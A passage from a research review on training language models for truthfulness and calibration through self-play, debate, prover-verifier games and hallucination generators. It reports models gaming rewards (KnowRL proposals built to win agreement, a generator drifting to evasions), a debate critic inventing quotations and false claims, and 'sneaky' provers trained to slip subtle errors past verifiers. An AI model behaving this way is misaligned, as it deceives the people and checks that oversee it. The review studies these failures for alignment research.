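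| | Helper 2 searches | Helper 2 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Helper 1 searches | $\bar\alpha-\delta,\ \ \bar\alpha-\delta$ | $\alpha_1-\delta,\ \ \alpha_1$ |
| Helper 1 guesses | $\alpha_2,\ \ \alpha_2-\delta$ | $\beta,\ \ \beta$ |

Take a medical question on which a PubMed search gives the right answer 80% of the time, a Wikipedia search 50% and a guess 40%. With a search cost of 0.05, the rewards are:

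| | Wikipedia helper searches | Wikipedia helper guesses |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed helper searches | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.75, 0.80 |
| PubMed helper guesses | 0.50, 0.45 | 0.40, 0.40 |

The top-right cell is the only equilibrium, meaning the only cell in which neither helper can gain by changing only its own choice. If the PubMed helper stopped searching, its reward would fall from 0.75 to 0.40. If the Wikipedia helper started searching, its reward would fall from 0.80 to 0.60, partly because the asker could no longer tell which answer was better. In this equilibrium, a confident mark identifies the helper with the better tool.

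The outcome to avoid is the bottom left, where only helper 2 searches, with the worse tool. Helper 1 will switch to searching if $\bar\alpha - \delta > \alpha_2$, or equivalently $\alpha_1 > \alpha_2 + 2\delta$. Helper 2 will switch to guessing if $\alpha_2 < \beta + \delta$, because guessing is then better for it. The informative equilibrium is therefore unique if at least one of these conditions holds and helper 1 does better by searching alone than by guessing, meaning $\alpha_1 > \beta + \delta$. If $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are both below $\beta + \delta$, both helpers guess.

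If a Wikipedia search were right 75% of the time instead of 50%, neither condition would hold. The PubMed helper would get 0.75 if it left the search to the Wikipedia helper and only 0.725 if it also searched, so the bottom-left outcome would also be an equilibrium. This does little harm because it can happen only when the two tools' accuracies are within $2\delta$ of each other. In training, each search lowers the whole group's reward, but the conditions are the same because a helper's choice still adds or removes only its own search.

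The game has no option to answer confidently from memory. It gives a helper with the right tool a reason to sound confident, but it gives a model no reason to sound confident about facts it remembers. Eisenstein and colleagues acknowledge that this second behavior might not emerge, since both helpers have the same memory.

### What Gemma 2 9B learned

The training questions came from BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, and the less popular half of PopQA, a set of questions about people and things with Wikipedia pages. Before training, each search tool helped on only one of the sets. Searching PubMed raised the model's F1 on BioASQ from 0.41 to 0.51, while searching Wikipedia lowered it to 0.37. On PopQA, searching Wikipedia raised F1 from 0.16 to 0.37, while searching PubMed lowered it to 0.13.

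Eisenstein and colleagues tested a single copy of the model, working alone with one search tool. They compared it with the untrained model, which had an example of each action in its prompt, and with a model trained on labelled choices. To make the labels, they used the answer key to mark a question ANSWER if the model's best confident attempt had an F1 above 0.5, and HEDGE otherwise. The last four rows are for Natural Questions and EntityQuestions, which were not used in training. Each cell gives the F1, followed by the share of questions on which the model searched.

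| Questions | Search tool | Untrained | Collaborative self-play | Labelled choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | PubMed | 0.577 (98%) | 0.568 (23%) | 0.568 (18%) |
| BioASQ | Wikipedia | 0.423 (97%) | 0.538 (18%) | 0.542 (14%) |
| PopQA | PubMed | 0.112 (98%) | 0.235 (19%) | 0.243 (4%) |
| PopQA | Wikipedia | 0.338 (100%) | 0.321 (48%) | 0.293 (19%) |
| Natural Questions | PubMed | 0.267 (97%) | 0.377 (10%) | 0.375 (6%) |
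| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 0.407 (98%) | 0.404 (21%) | 0.395 (9%) |
| EntityQuestions | PubMed | 0.212 (98%) | 0.329 (13%) | 0.332 (6%) |
| EntityQuestions | Wikipedia | 0.521 (99%) | 0.434 (36%) | 0.373 (13%) |

The untrained model searched almost every time, even when its tool was unsuitable. With an unsuitable tool, self-play raised F1 by 11 to 12 points, mostly because the model stopped reading irrelevant passages. With a suitable tool, F1 fell slightly on three of the four question sets, but the model made far fewer searches. The fourth, EntityQuestions, asks about obscure facts that usually require a search. The self-play model searched Wikipedia too rarely on this set and lost almost 9 points, while the model trained on labelled choices lost almost 15.

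To test the hedging, Eisenstein and colleagues ranked questions by how strongly each model favoured ANSWER over HEDGE, then checked whether answers from memory were more accurate near the top of the ranking. On BioASQ and PopQA, the model trained on labelled choices ranked questions best. The self-play model did slightly worse, but much better than the untrained model. On the two unfamiliar sets, the three models performed similarly.

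They also ran a version in which the asker could see which helper sent each reply. The asker could then learn to trust the PubMed helper on medical questions and ignore the marks, so the helpers had less reason to hedge accurately. The resulting model was much worse at ranking its answers. This is good evidence that the calibration came from the incentive to inform the asker, not just from extra practice at answering questions.

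The reward still compares the final answer with a stored one, so self-play replaces the labels for behaviour but not the stored answers. The asker also still has an incentive to guess. In principle, a learned evaluator could score the answer instead, but Eisenstein and colleagues did not try this.

The same approach can teach a model to handle ambiguous questions. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on questions such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, which could refer to the men's or the women's team. One copy of the model plays a user with a particular meaning in mind. The other can guess the meaning, answer for several meanings or ask which one the user intends. Its prompt gives the penalty for each clarifying question and each word, and the reward is accuracy minus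 those penalties. If the two meanings are equally likely and the model knows both answers, a guess is right half the time, so asking scores higher on average than guessing when its penalty is less than 50 points on a 100-point accuracy scale.

A lucky guess about the user's meaning could again earn the highest reward, so Berant and colleagues average each action sequence's reward over all the meanings before choosing what to train on. They report higher accuracy and reward, including at costs the model had not seen in training. This scheme also scores answers against an answer key.

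### KnowRL: rewarding consistent self-judgements

*KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) rewards a model for judging its own abilities consistently, which requires no answer key during training. The model first proposes tasks it considers feasible for itself and, separately, tasks it considers infeasible. Its prompt contains a few examples, initially from a set of 100 that the model wrote and people checked. The model then judges each proposed task eight times. The reward is the share of judgments that agree with the majority, so six "feasible" and two "infeasible" earn 0.75. Reinforcement learning uses these rewards to update the model, and tasks with strong agreement can serve as examples in later rounds.

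KnowRL favours tasks on which the model's verdicts do not vary, whereas a learnability reward favours questions of middling difficulty. The models learned to exploit this by proposing overly simple or overly complex tasks, with wording that reliably produced agreement. Kale and Dhami then filtered out near-duplicates, garbled text and words such as "image" and "video", which make it obvious that a text-only model can't do the task.

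Kale and Dhami compare their trained models only with the untrained versions. They report relative gains of up to 28% in accuracy and 12% in F1. Over 30 rounds, accuracy rose from 33.6% to 43.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 39.2% to 48.3% for Qwen 2.5 7B. "Accuracy" here means how often a model's later verdict on a task matches the label under which it proposed the task, so a model could score 100% with false beliefs about its abilities. The measure is also close to what the training rewards.

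The F1 gains are better evidence because they come from SelfAware, a dataset with its own labels for which questions are answerable. On 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions, F1 rose from 56.1% to 63.1% for Llama and from 62.2% to 68.3% for Qwen. If this is the F1 for detecting unanswerable questions, a model that called every question unanswerable would score 66.7%, so part of the gain could come from calling more questions unanswerable.

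The proposed tasks may also have little to do with factual knowledge. One of Llama's infeasible tasks was to identify the exact cause of the Permian–Triassic extinction with "irrefutable evidence", which nobody could do. One of Qwen's was to extract social security numbers from customers' emails, which a model might refuse to do even if it could. Neither task helps a model recognise when it has misremembered a fact, such as a date.

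Another problem is that the published settings list a temperature of 0 for the self-judgements, which removes the randomness from the model's output. Eight verdicts on the same task should then be almost identical, so nearly every task would earn the full reward. Unless the listing is a mistake, it is unclear what the models could have learned from this reward.

### Learning to check an answer before giving it

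Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, also use consistency, but they add an answer key to decide which examples the model should learn from. Their method, VeriFY, trains a model to question its own first answer. In one training example, the model is asked who was president when the first Peanuts cartoon appeared and answers Eisenhower. A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, then writes a follow-up question asking which US leader held office in the year the strip first appeared. The smaller model answers Truman, reads this exchange and changes its answer to the original question to Truman. Because its first and revised answers disagree, the example ends with the model declining to answer, even though Truman is correct.

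Altinisik and colleagues built these examples from the training questions in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions with stored answers. They kept an example only if the revised answer agreed with a correct first answer or disagreed with a wrong one. They then fine-tuned the model to write the whole check itself. To avoid teaching it false answers such as "Eisenhower", they masked them, which means they left them in the text but excluded them from the loss.

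One baseline is knowledge probing, which, like R-Tuning, trains the model to decline questions it got wrong. Another is self-consistency, which involves no training. The model answers a question several more times and abstains unless at least half of the new answers support the first. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA:

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 77.0% | 22.0% | 0.9% |
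| Knowledge probing | 64.3% | 6.9% | 28.8% |
| Self-consistency | 74.0% | 11.3% | 14.6% |
| VeriFY without masking | 70.5% | 6.6% | 22.9% |
| VeriFY with masking | 74.3% | 9.7% | 16.0% |

With masking, VeriFY eliminated more than half of the errors and lowered the share of correct answers by fewer than 3 points. As with TruthRL, the improvement in truthfulness came from abstention. The advantage over self-consistency is small for this model but much larger for Qwen2.5-3B, which answered 50.0% of questions correctly with VeriFY and 14.8% with self-consistency. However, Altinisik and colleagues found that small models often failed to compare their own answers reliably, so using a stronger model for the comparison might close much of the gap.

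Masking made Gemma 2 9B abstain less, so it gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. The results for Llama 3.2 3B fit the intended explanation better, since masking reduced its errors from 14.9% to 12.4%.

The checking behavior carried over to other questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, Gemma 2 9B's error rate fell from 46.7% to 23.7%, while its share of correct answers fell from 37.0% to 30.2%. Knowledge probing reduced errors further, to 8.5%, but left only 15.7% correct. The training examples did not transfer well between model families. When Gemma 2 9B trained on examples generated by Qwen2.5-7B, it abstained on only 1.5% of TriviaQA questions. With examples from the smaller Gemma 2 2B, it abstained on 16.8%, about as often as with its own. Examples did not always transfer well within a family either. Gemma 2 2B abstained on only 4.3% of questions after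 training on the 9B model's examples, compared with 28.1% after training on its own.

### When a model is consistently wrong

KnowRL's reward can be higher for a consistent error than for an uncertain judgement that is closer to the truth. If a model can't do a task but judges it feasible in all eight verdicts, the reward is 1. If it correctly judges the task infeasible in five verdicts and feasible in three, the reward is only 0.625. With eight independent verdicts, the expected reward is 0.90 whether each is right 90% of the time or 10% of the time. It is 0.72 at 30% and 0.64 at 50%, so a model that is usually wrong about a task would lose reward by becoming less sure. A unanimous false verdict can also add the task to the examples for later rounds.

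Stable errors are common enough to matter for factual questions too. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. They counted such errors on science and trivia questions in Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

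Checking whether a model's answers agree can't catch these errors. Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, its AUROC was 0.88 on inconsistent errors but 0.46, slightly worse than chance, on self-consistent ones. Asking the model whether its answer was true worked somewhat better on the self-consistent errors, with an AUROC of 0.63.

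VeriFY's follow-up questions might expose some errors that plain resampling misses, because they approach the fact from a different direction. If the false answer survives these questions, a check against the answer key removes the example from the training data. This keeps training from reinforcing the error, but it also means the model never sees an example in which it should distrust a consistent answer.

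Collaborative self-play can correct a stable error if a search finds the right answer. Guessing then gets a reward of 0 every time and searching gets almost 1, so the model learns to search. If searching doesn't help either, no action sequence averages a reward above 0.1 and the question isn't used for training.

A different model may also expose the error. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. The Llama model is five times larger and probably knows more of the answers, so equally capable models could share more errors.

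## Adversarial self-play in front of a judge

In debate, two copies of a model defend different answers to a question, even when both would have given the same false answer on their own. A judge decides which answer is right, and training rewards each copy for winning. The judge can be a person or a weaker model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise models on questions that the judge can't answer alone.

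The debate proposal depends on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. Suppose one debater says that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis and cites a medical trial. Its opponent only has to show that the trial found no link, and the judge only has to check that one point instead of reviewing the whole subject. If most lies can be refuted this way, true answers should win more debates, and a model that could choose its side would do best to choose the true one.

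The claim could fail if a dishonest debater builds an argument so complicated that nobody can find the flaw, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. Two copies of one model also share the same misconceptions, so the debater with the true answer may know nothing that supports it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for what they believe, which could make this worse because a model that believes a misconception would then defend it better than the truth.

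Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one copy of the model defends one answer without an opponent. In many experiments this consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always believed the consultant would be right on 50% of questions.

### Debates about a story the judge can't read

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested whether a judge becomes more accurate as debaters learn to win. They used the hard questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories. One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended the wrong option that human annotators had marked as the most tempting. Both debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Each debater gave two speeches. The first speeches were simultaneous,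 so only the second could respond to the other side. The judge then picked a winner and gave its confidence, from 50% to 100%.

Arnesen and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, after fine-tuning it on people's verdicts in earlier debates and consultancies. Without the fine-tuning, the model was overconfident and agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, which would have made consultancy too easy to beat.

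The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B. They first learned from transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4, then from their own debates through a modified form of DPO. At each turn, the debater in training wrote two alternative speeches, which gave four possible endings to each debate. A speech's reward $r$ was the judge's final confidence in that debater's side, averaged over the endings that followed the speech. Ordinary DPO would use only the fact that one speech did better than the other. Arnesen and colleagues instead trained the model to prefer speech $y_0$ to speech $y_1$ with probability

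$$P(y_0 \succ y_1) = \sigma\big(\gamma\,(r_0 - r_1)\big), \qquad \gamma = 7$$

If the judge's confidence is 80% after one speech and 60% after the other, the target probability is 0.80. If the judge's confidence is 51% and 50%, the target is 0.52, so a difference that may be noise hardly changes the model. The reward doesn't use the correct answer.

Training raised the debaters' win rate against other versions of the model from 31% to 67%. Over the same period, the judge's accuracy on 433 test questions rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants went from convincing the judge 36% of the time to about half the time, but the judge's accuracy with them showed no upward trend.

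Arnesen and colleagues added two stronger versions of consultancy to find out why debate did better. These are the judge's average accuracies across all stages of training:

| Method | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | The case for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | The case for each answer, separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, written without sight of each other | 75% |
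| Debate | Both cases together, with replies | 77% |

Most of debate's 9-point advantage over single consultancy therefore comes from the judge hearing both sides. Replies account for at most the other 2 points, and perhaps none, because the judge was just as accurate when each debater gave only one speech, without replies. Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that refutation affected the verdicts, so the experiment supports debate as a method but not the original explanation of why it should work.

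Training against an opponent may still have improved what the models learned. By the end of training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. The consultants quoted 70% fewer, though this drop was barely significant, and almost all the quotations in their second speech were repeated from their first. The debaters' win rates with the trained judge also correlated closely with their win rates with an untrained GPT-4o (0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants). This suggests that the consultants had partly learned tricks specific to the trained judge.

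People wrote the wrong answers in this experiment as exam options. Truthfulness training has to correct the false answers a model produces itself, and those may be harder to refute because the opponent is prone to the same errors. One of the two answers debated was also always correct. On an open question, a model that strongly favors a false answer might never propose the true one, so the debate would be between two false answers.

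Arnesen and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy but did not test whether the trained model answered more truthfully when asked a question directly. Each debater practised defending both the right and the wrong answer to every question, so half its training rewarded persuasive arguments for something false. The right answer was whatever a fictional story said, so the judge's task was closer to checking faithfulness to the story than checking truth.

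### Helpful and sneaky provers

In a prover-verifier game, the judge learns too. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) describes OpenAI's version. A large model, the prover, writes solutions to school mathematics problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The prover is prompted to convince the verifier with either a correct solution (the "helpful" role) or a wrong one (the "sneaky" role).

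The purpose was to make solutions easy to check. When Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover only to get the right answer, its accuracy rose but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unreadable. Human contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

The game proceeds in rounds:

1. A fresh copy of the verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its training data mix solutions from the original prover with solutions from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct.
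2. A fresh copy of the prover trains against this verifier by reinforcement learning, playing both roles.
3. The new prover's solutions go into the mix for the next round.

The verifier therefore sees the tricks that fooled its predecessors, and the next sneaky prover has to find new ones. To set the reward, Kirchner and colleagues compared the verifier's score for each solution with the average for other attempts at the same problem in the same role. If a solution scores above average by $v$, the rewards are:

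| Solution | Helpful role | Sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, above average | $+v$ | $-v$ |
| Wrong, above average | $-v$ | $+v$ |
| Any other solution | −1 | −1 |

The last row means that a helpful prover earns −1 even for a correct solution if the verifier doesn't find it convincing enough. A simpler reward worked worse. It gave the verifier's score to any solution that suited the role and a fixed penalty to the rest. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that under this reward the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could recognise a sneaky solution without finding its error. TruthfulQA's true and false options allow the same kind of shortcut, and so could a generator that writes hallucinations for a detector.

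Over successive rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to check as the original model's and were correct much more often. It still solved fewer problems than the prover trained only for correctness, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

The sneaky prover's early solutions contained several obvious mistakes. Later ones tended to have a single subtle mistake, such as an equation that misstated one sentence of the problem. The contractors caught fewer of these over time, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that the study behind this result had design flaws.

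The verifier also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues attacked it with separately trained sneaky provers, which needed more training steps to succeed after each round. After the first round, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's training compute withstood all the attacks for 8,000 steps, while one with a thousandth remained vulnerable for several rounds. But a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model. If so, schemes in which a model judges a copy of itself may have the same weakness.

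All of this depended on an answer key, which determined which solutions the verifier learned to score highly and whether the prover had done what its role required. The game therefore shows that a model can learn to give correct answers in a form that is easier to check, but not that a verifier can replace the key. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and another, the translator, turn the solution into a proof that a verifier can check. This version also needs a key, because it has a sneaky translator that receives the correct answer in order to avoid it.

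Anthropic (2023) had trained a debate judge in a similar way, alongside the debaters and on questions with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues have since described the judge as becoming more accurate, but Arnesen and colleagues, also writing later, say the work did not show a significant increase in accuracy.

### Debate as a reward without an answer key

The training experiments of 2026 mostly used mathematics and reading comprehension. They can show whether debate works as a reward without an answer key, but they do not directly test whether it corrects false beliefs about the world.

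The strongest positive result comes from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study that measured the model's own answers and not just the judge's verdicts. One copy of a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, the generator, solves a competition-style mathematics problem. Another copy, the critic, argues that the solution is wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that does not change during training, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favour the generator, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. Kenton and colleagues used stored answers only to measure the results. These are the best accuracies on problems that the model had not trained on:

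| Source of the reward | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Stored answers | 77.3% |

Debate gained only 2 points over the judge alone, though that is 45% of what stored answers gained. The larger benefit came later in training, when the critic kept accuracy close to its peak. Without a critic, accuracy fell as the generator learned to mislead the judge. This matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

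In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favour long arguments. Kenton and colleagues prevented this with a limit of 50 to 150 words, which also stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors. They expect the critic to exploit the judge unless something restricts it.

The critic also did not learn to be honest. One version of its prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, but its reward was higher when the generator lost, and by late in training it rarely conceded. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. Letting the generator reply made the weakened judge more reliable and raised the generator's accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal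 judge. This is stronger evidence that replies help than Arnesen and colleagues found. However, the two roles share parameters, so the training that improved the model's solutions also taught it to make false claims as a critic.

Kenton and colleagues then trained the critic alone, using stored answers. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. A model may therefore recognise an error and still fail to persuade a weaker judge of it, which counts against the idea that lies are easy to refute.

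It isn't clear whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a critic that did not learn gave no improvement over the judge alone. Arcadia Alignment (2026), a research group, found the opposite in an experiment that simulated training instead of running it, by generating many solutions and criticisms and selecting those that did best with the judge. On coding problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs, adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate, but selecting the strongest criticisms had no measurable effect. The experiment used only 28 questions, and selection can't teach a model a trick that works on every question, which is the kind of trick a learning critic may be most useful against.

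A different protocol, prover-estimator debate, failed outright in *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026). It is meant to stop a debater from hiding a flaw in a complicated argument. The prover claims that an answer is correct and breaks this claim into smaller ones. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, and the prover picks the one on which it thinks the estimator is most mistaken. They repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for a stronger model to check. In theory, a dishonest prover gains nothing if the estimator is well calibrated.

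Guan and Hou trained both roles on QuALITY questions and found that the models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative behaviour. They blame a mismatch between what the theory rewards and what gradient-based training can learn, and argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. But the models had only 1 billion parameters, and they updated the prover only once every five rounds, at most 20 times in total. Even without training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. The result shows that the guarantee doesn't automatically hold for real models, but it is weak evidence about larger ones.

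*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) reports that a model trained on debates also became more accurate when answering alone. The model's reward came from verifiable answers rather than a judge, so the result does not show whether debate training can work without an answer key.

### Evidence from debates without training

Some experiments without training test debate on a model's own errors, which Arnesen and colleagues did not do. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. Judges classified the solutions better with debate than with consultancy in three of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. In those three, debate lowered the judge's false-positive rate (the share of wrong solutions that it accepted) by 7 to 10 points. Accepting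 a wrong solution is the more harmful error in training because it reinforces that solution.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. This suggests that debate may not correct misconceptions the debaters and the judge share, since no critic would then have the advantage that debate seems to require. Later replies made no measurable difference, so a single criticism provided most of the benefit.

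For factual claims, the evidence comes from human judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged COVID-19 claims more accurately after a debate between models than after hearing from a single adviser, even when they started with strong beliefs. The debaters relied mainly on evidence. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a difference between human judges and weaker model judges, so debate may not help a weaker model in the same way. This matters because training needs a model as the judge, since people can't read millions of debates.

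Weaker models can reject many false answers when the deception is simple. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the correct answers to 198 difficult science questions and told to argue for a wrong answer to each. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which did not know about these instructions, accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers. When Sonnet also knew that its verifier was a smaller model and had to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 9.1%. Sonnet was only prompted to deceive, however, whereas OpenAI's sneaky provers trained against their verifier and, in the first few rounds, learned to write wrong solutions that scored as highly as correct ones.

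## Generating convincing false answers

OpenAI's sneaky provers wrote wrong solutions to mathematics problems with stored answers, so it was easy to confirm that a solution was wrong. A detector trained to recognise factual falsehoods also needs wrong answers to learn from. Each one must actually be false, or the detector learns to reject the truth. It must also be plausible, or the detector learns to reject only nonsense that no model would produce. Finally, the detector must sometimes miss it, because an example that the detector always judges correctly gives GRPO no training signal.

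### Four attempts at one false answer

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, give the example of a question about the English chemist who discovered thallium independently of Claude-Auguste Lamy. In what year did he die? The chemist is William Crookes, and the answer is 1919. Suppose a generator, the role that writes false answers, makes four attempts:

| Attempt | Kind | Effect on the detector |
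|---|---|---|
| "Crookes died in 1066." | Absurd | It rejects this every time and learns nothing |
| "Crookes died in 1919." | Accidentally true | It learns to reject a true answer |
| "Crookes was a prominent chemist of the mid-19th century." | Evasive | It learns to reject an answer with no false claim in it |
| "Crookes died in 1905." | Convincing | It has to check the date |

The demands that an answer be both false and convincing conflict, because the surest way to get an answer past a good detector is to write a true one. Suppose a generator writes 100 answers, of which 90 are false and 10 accidentally true, and the detector flags 80% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. Then 18 false answers and 9 true ones get past it. If a developer keeps these answers as examples of the hardest falsehoods, a third of them are mislabeled because they are true. If the detector improves and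 flags 95% of the false answers, only 4 or 5 false answers get through with the same 9 true ones, and about two thirds of the labels are wrong.

Removing the true answers requires knowing the truth, which the detector is supposed to supply. A stored correct answer solves this. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) instructs a model to make one mistake in a school mathematics problem and carry it through to the end, then keeps the solution only if its final number differs from the stored answer.

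### Two roles from one model

Hallucination Self-Play avoids part of this labelling problem by testing faithfulness to a given document instead of truth, so a hallucination here is an unfaithful answer. The detector and the generator start as copies of the same base model, and training has five steps:

1. One copy becomes the detector. It reads a document and an answer and lists the unsupported passages, so an empty list means that the answer is faithful. It first learns this from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the hallucinations in models' responses.
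2. The other copy becomes the generator. It receives a question and some passages from HotpotQA, and a prompt asks it for a plausible answer that contradicts the passages or goes beyond them. The prompt doesn't prescribe any particular kind of error.
3. With the detector frozen, GRPO trains the generator to write hallucinations that the detector usually misses.
4. The new generator, now frozen, writes a fresh set of hallucinations. Yang and colleagues keep the ones that earn a positive reward against the current detector and add faithful answers from the base model to balance them.
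5. GRPO trains the detector on this mixture, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The next round starts again at step 3.

In one version, the detector writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. RAGTruth has no examples of such reasoning, so Yang and colleagues sampled it from the base model and kept the attempts that found every passage the annotators had marked.

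### Rewarding errors that are hard to spot

To score a hallucination, the detector judges it ten times with some randomness. If $p$ is the share of tries in which it catches the hallucination, the generator's basic reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p = 0 \\ 1 - p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An answer earns 0.8 if the detector catches it in two of ten tries, and 0.1 if the detector catches it in nine. An answer that the detector never catches earns 0, because it may be too hard for the detector to learn from or may not be a hallucination.

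The highest possible reward is 0.9, for an answer caught exactly once. Aiming for that is risky, though, because luck decides whether the detector catches a very difficult answer once or never. If the detector has a probability $q$ of catching the answer on each try, and the tries are independent, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = (1-q) - (1-q)^{10}$$

The first term is the average share of misses, and the second removes the cases in which all ten tries miss. At $q = 0.1$, the answer has a 35% chance of earning nothing, and the expected reward is 0.55. The expected reward peaks at about 0.70 when $q \approx 0.23$, so it is highest for hallucinations that the detector catches about a quarter of the time. A typical learnability reward for questions peaks at a success rate of one half.

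### Checking that the answer is unsupported

By itself, this reward encourages the generator to write faithful answers. If the detector accepts a faithful answer nine times out of ten and flags it once, the generator gets a reward of 0.9 and the detector trains on a mislabeled example.

Yang and colleagues therefore give the reward only if the generator's text passes at least one of two checks, and give 0 otherwise. The text passes the first check if it does not contain HotpotQA's stored correct answer. A string search looks for the exact words, and the base model looks for aliases and variants. The second check extracts names, dates and similar items from the text and passes it if at least one of them appears in neither the question nor the passages.

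A refusal or an evasion also leaves out the correct answer, so it would pass the first check. The generator began producing such answers during training, so Yang and colleagues gave these trivial answers a reward of −1. They detect refusals with a keyword search and evasions by prompting the base model.

Suppose the four answers about Crookes form one GRPO group and the detector catches "1905" in two of ten tries. The absurd answer gets a reward of 0 because the detector always catches it, the true one gets 0 because it fails the checks, the evasive one gets −1, and the convincing one gets 0.8. Their advantages are 0.08, 0.08, −1.49 and 1.33. The update therefore makes the convincing answer much more likely and the evasive one much less likely, and hardly affects the other two.

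The checks are approximate. "Crookes died the year after the First World War ended" is true, but it doesn't contain "1919", and it mentions a war that the passages may not. It could therefore pass both checks and enter the training data as a hallucination. That label would be wrong for a detector of false answers, though it is defensible for a detector of unfaithful ones, since the passages may not say when the war ended.

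To measure what the checks contribute, Yang and colleagues had generators trained with and without them write 500 answers each, then read ten from each set:

| Version | Genuine hallucinations, out of 10 | Answers with a positive reward, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| All checks | 9 | 91 |
| No penalty for trivial answers | 7 | 277 |
| No check that the answer is unsupported | 0 | 500 |
| Neither | 0 | 500 |

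Ten answers is a small sample, but the drop from nine to none is too large to be chance. The 95% confidence intervals are about 55% to almost 100% for nine out of ten, and 0% to 31% for none out of ten. The difference between nine and seven could easily be luck. The average reward without the unsupported-answer check was 1.000, but the published formula can't give more than 0.9 with ten tries, so that version may have used a slightly different reward.

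### What the detector gained

Yang and colleagues tested the detector on RAGTruth's question answering, summaries and descriptions of structured data. Recall is here the share of hallucinated responses that it flags, and precision the share of flagged responses that really are hallucinated. These are the averages for the version of Qwen2.5-7B that writes out its reasoning:

| Training | Recall | Precision | F1 |
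|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on human labels, without self-play | 63.1 | 79.6 | 70.1 |
| Self-play, round 1 | 69.9 | 77.1 | 72.9 |
| Self-play, round 2 | 70.8 | 77.5 | 73.8 |
| Self-play, round 3 | 72.4 | 77.2 | 74.3 |

After three rounds, the detector performed about as well as the much larger GPT-4o, which scored 74.5 when prompted to reason. Most of the gain came from descriptions of structured data, where F1 rose by 9.2 points. On question answering, the only task used in self-play training, it rose by 1.4. The detector may therefore have learned to check more thoroughly without learning much about the kind of error the generator was being trained to produce.

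Human labels still helped more than self-play. A simpler detector that output only a verdict, without reasoning, reached an F1 of 78.9 after ordinary fine-tuning on RAGTruth, well above the reasoning version after all three rounds of self-play. One round of self-play raised the simpler detector's score to 80.5, and the Llama 3.1 8B version improved from 77.3 to 78.4.

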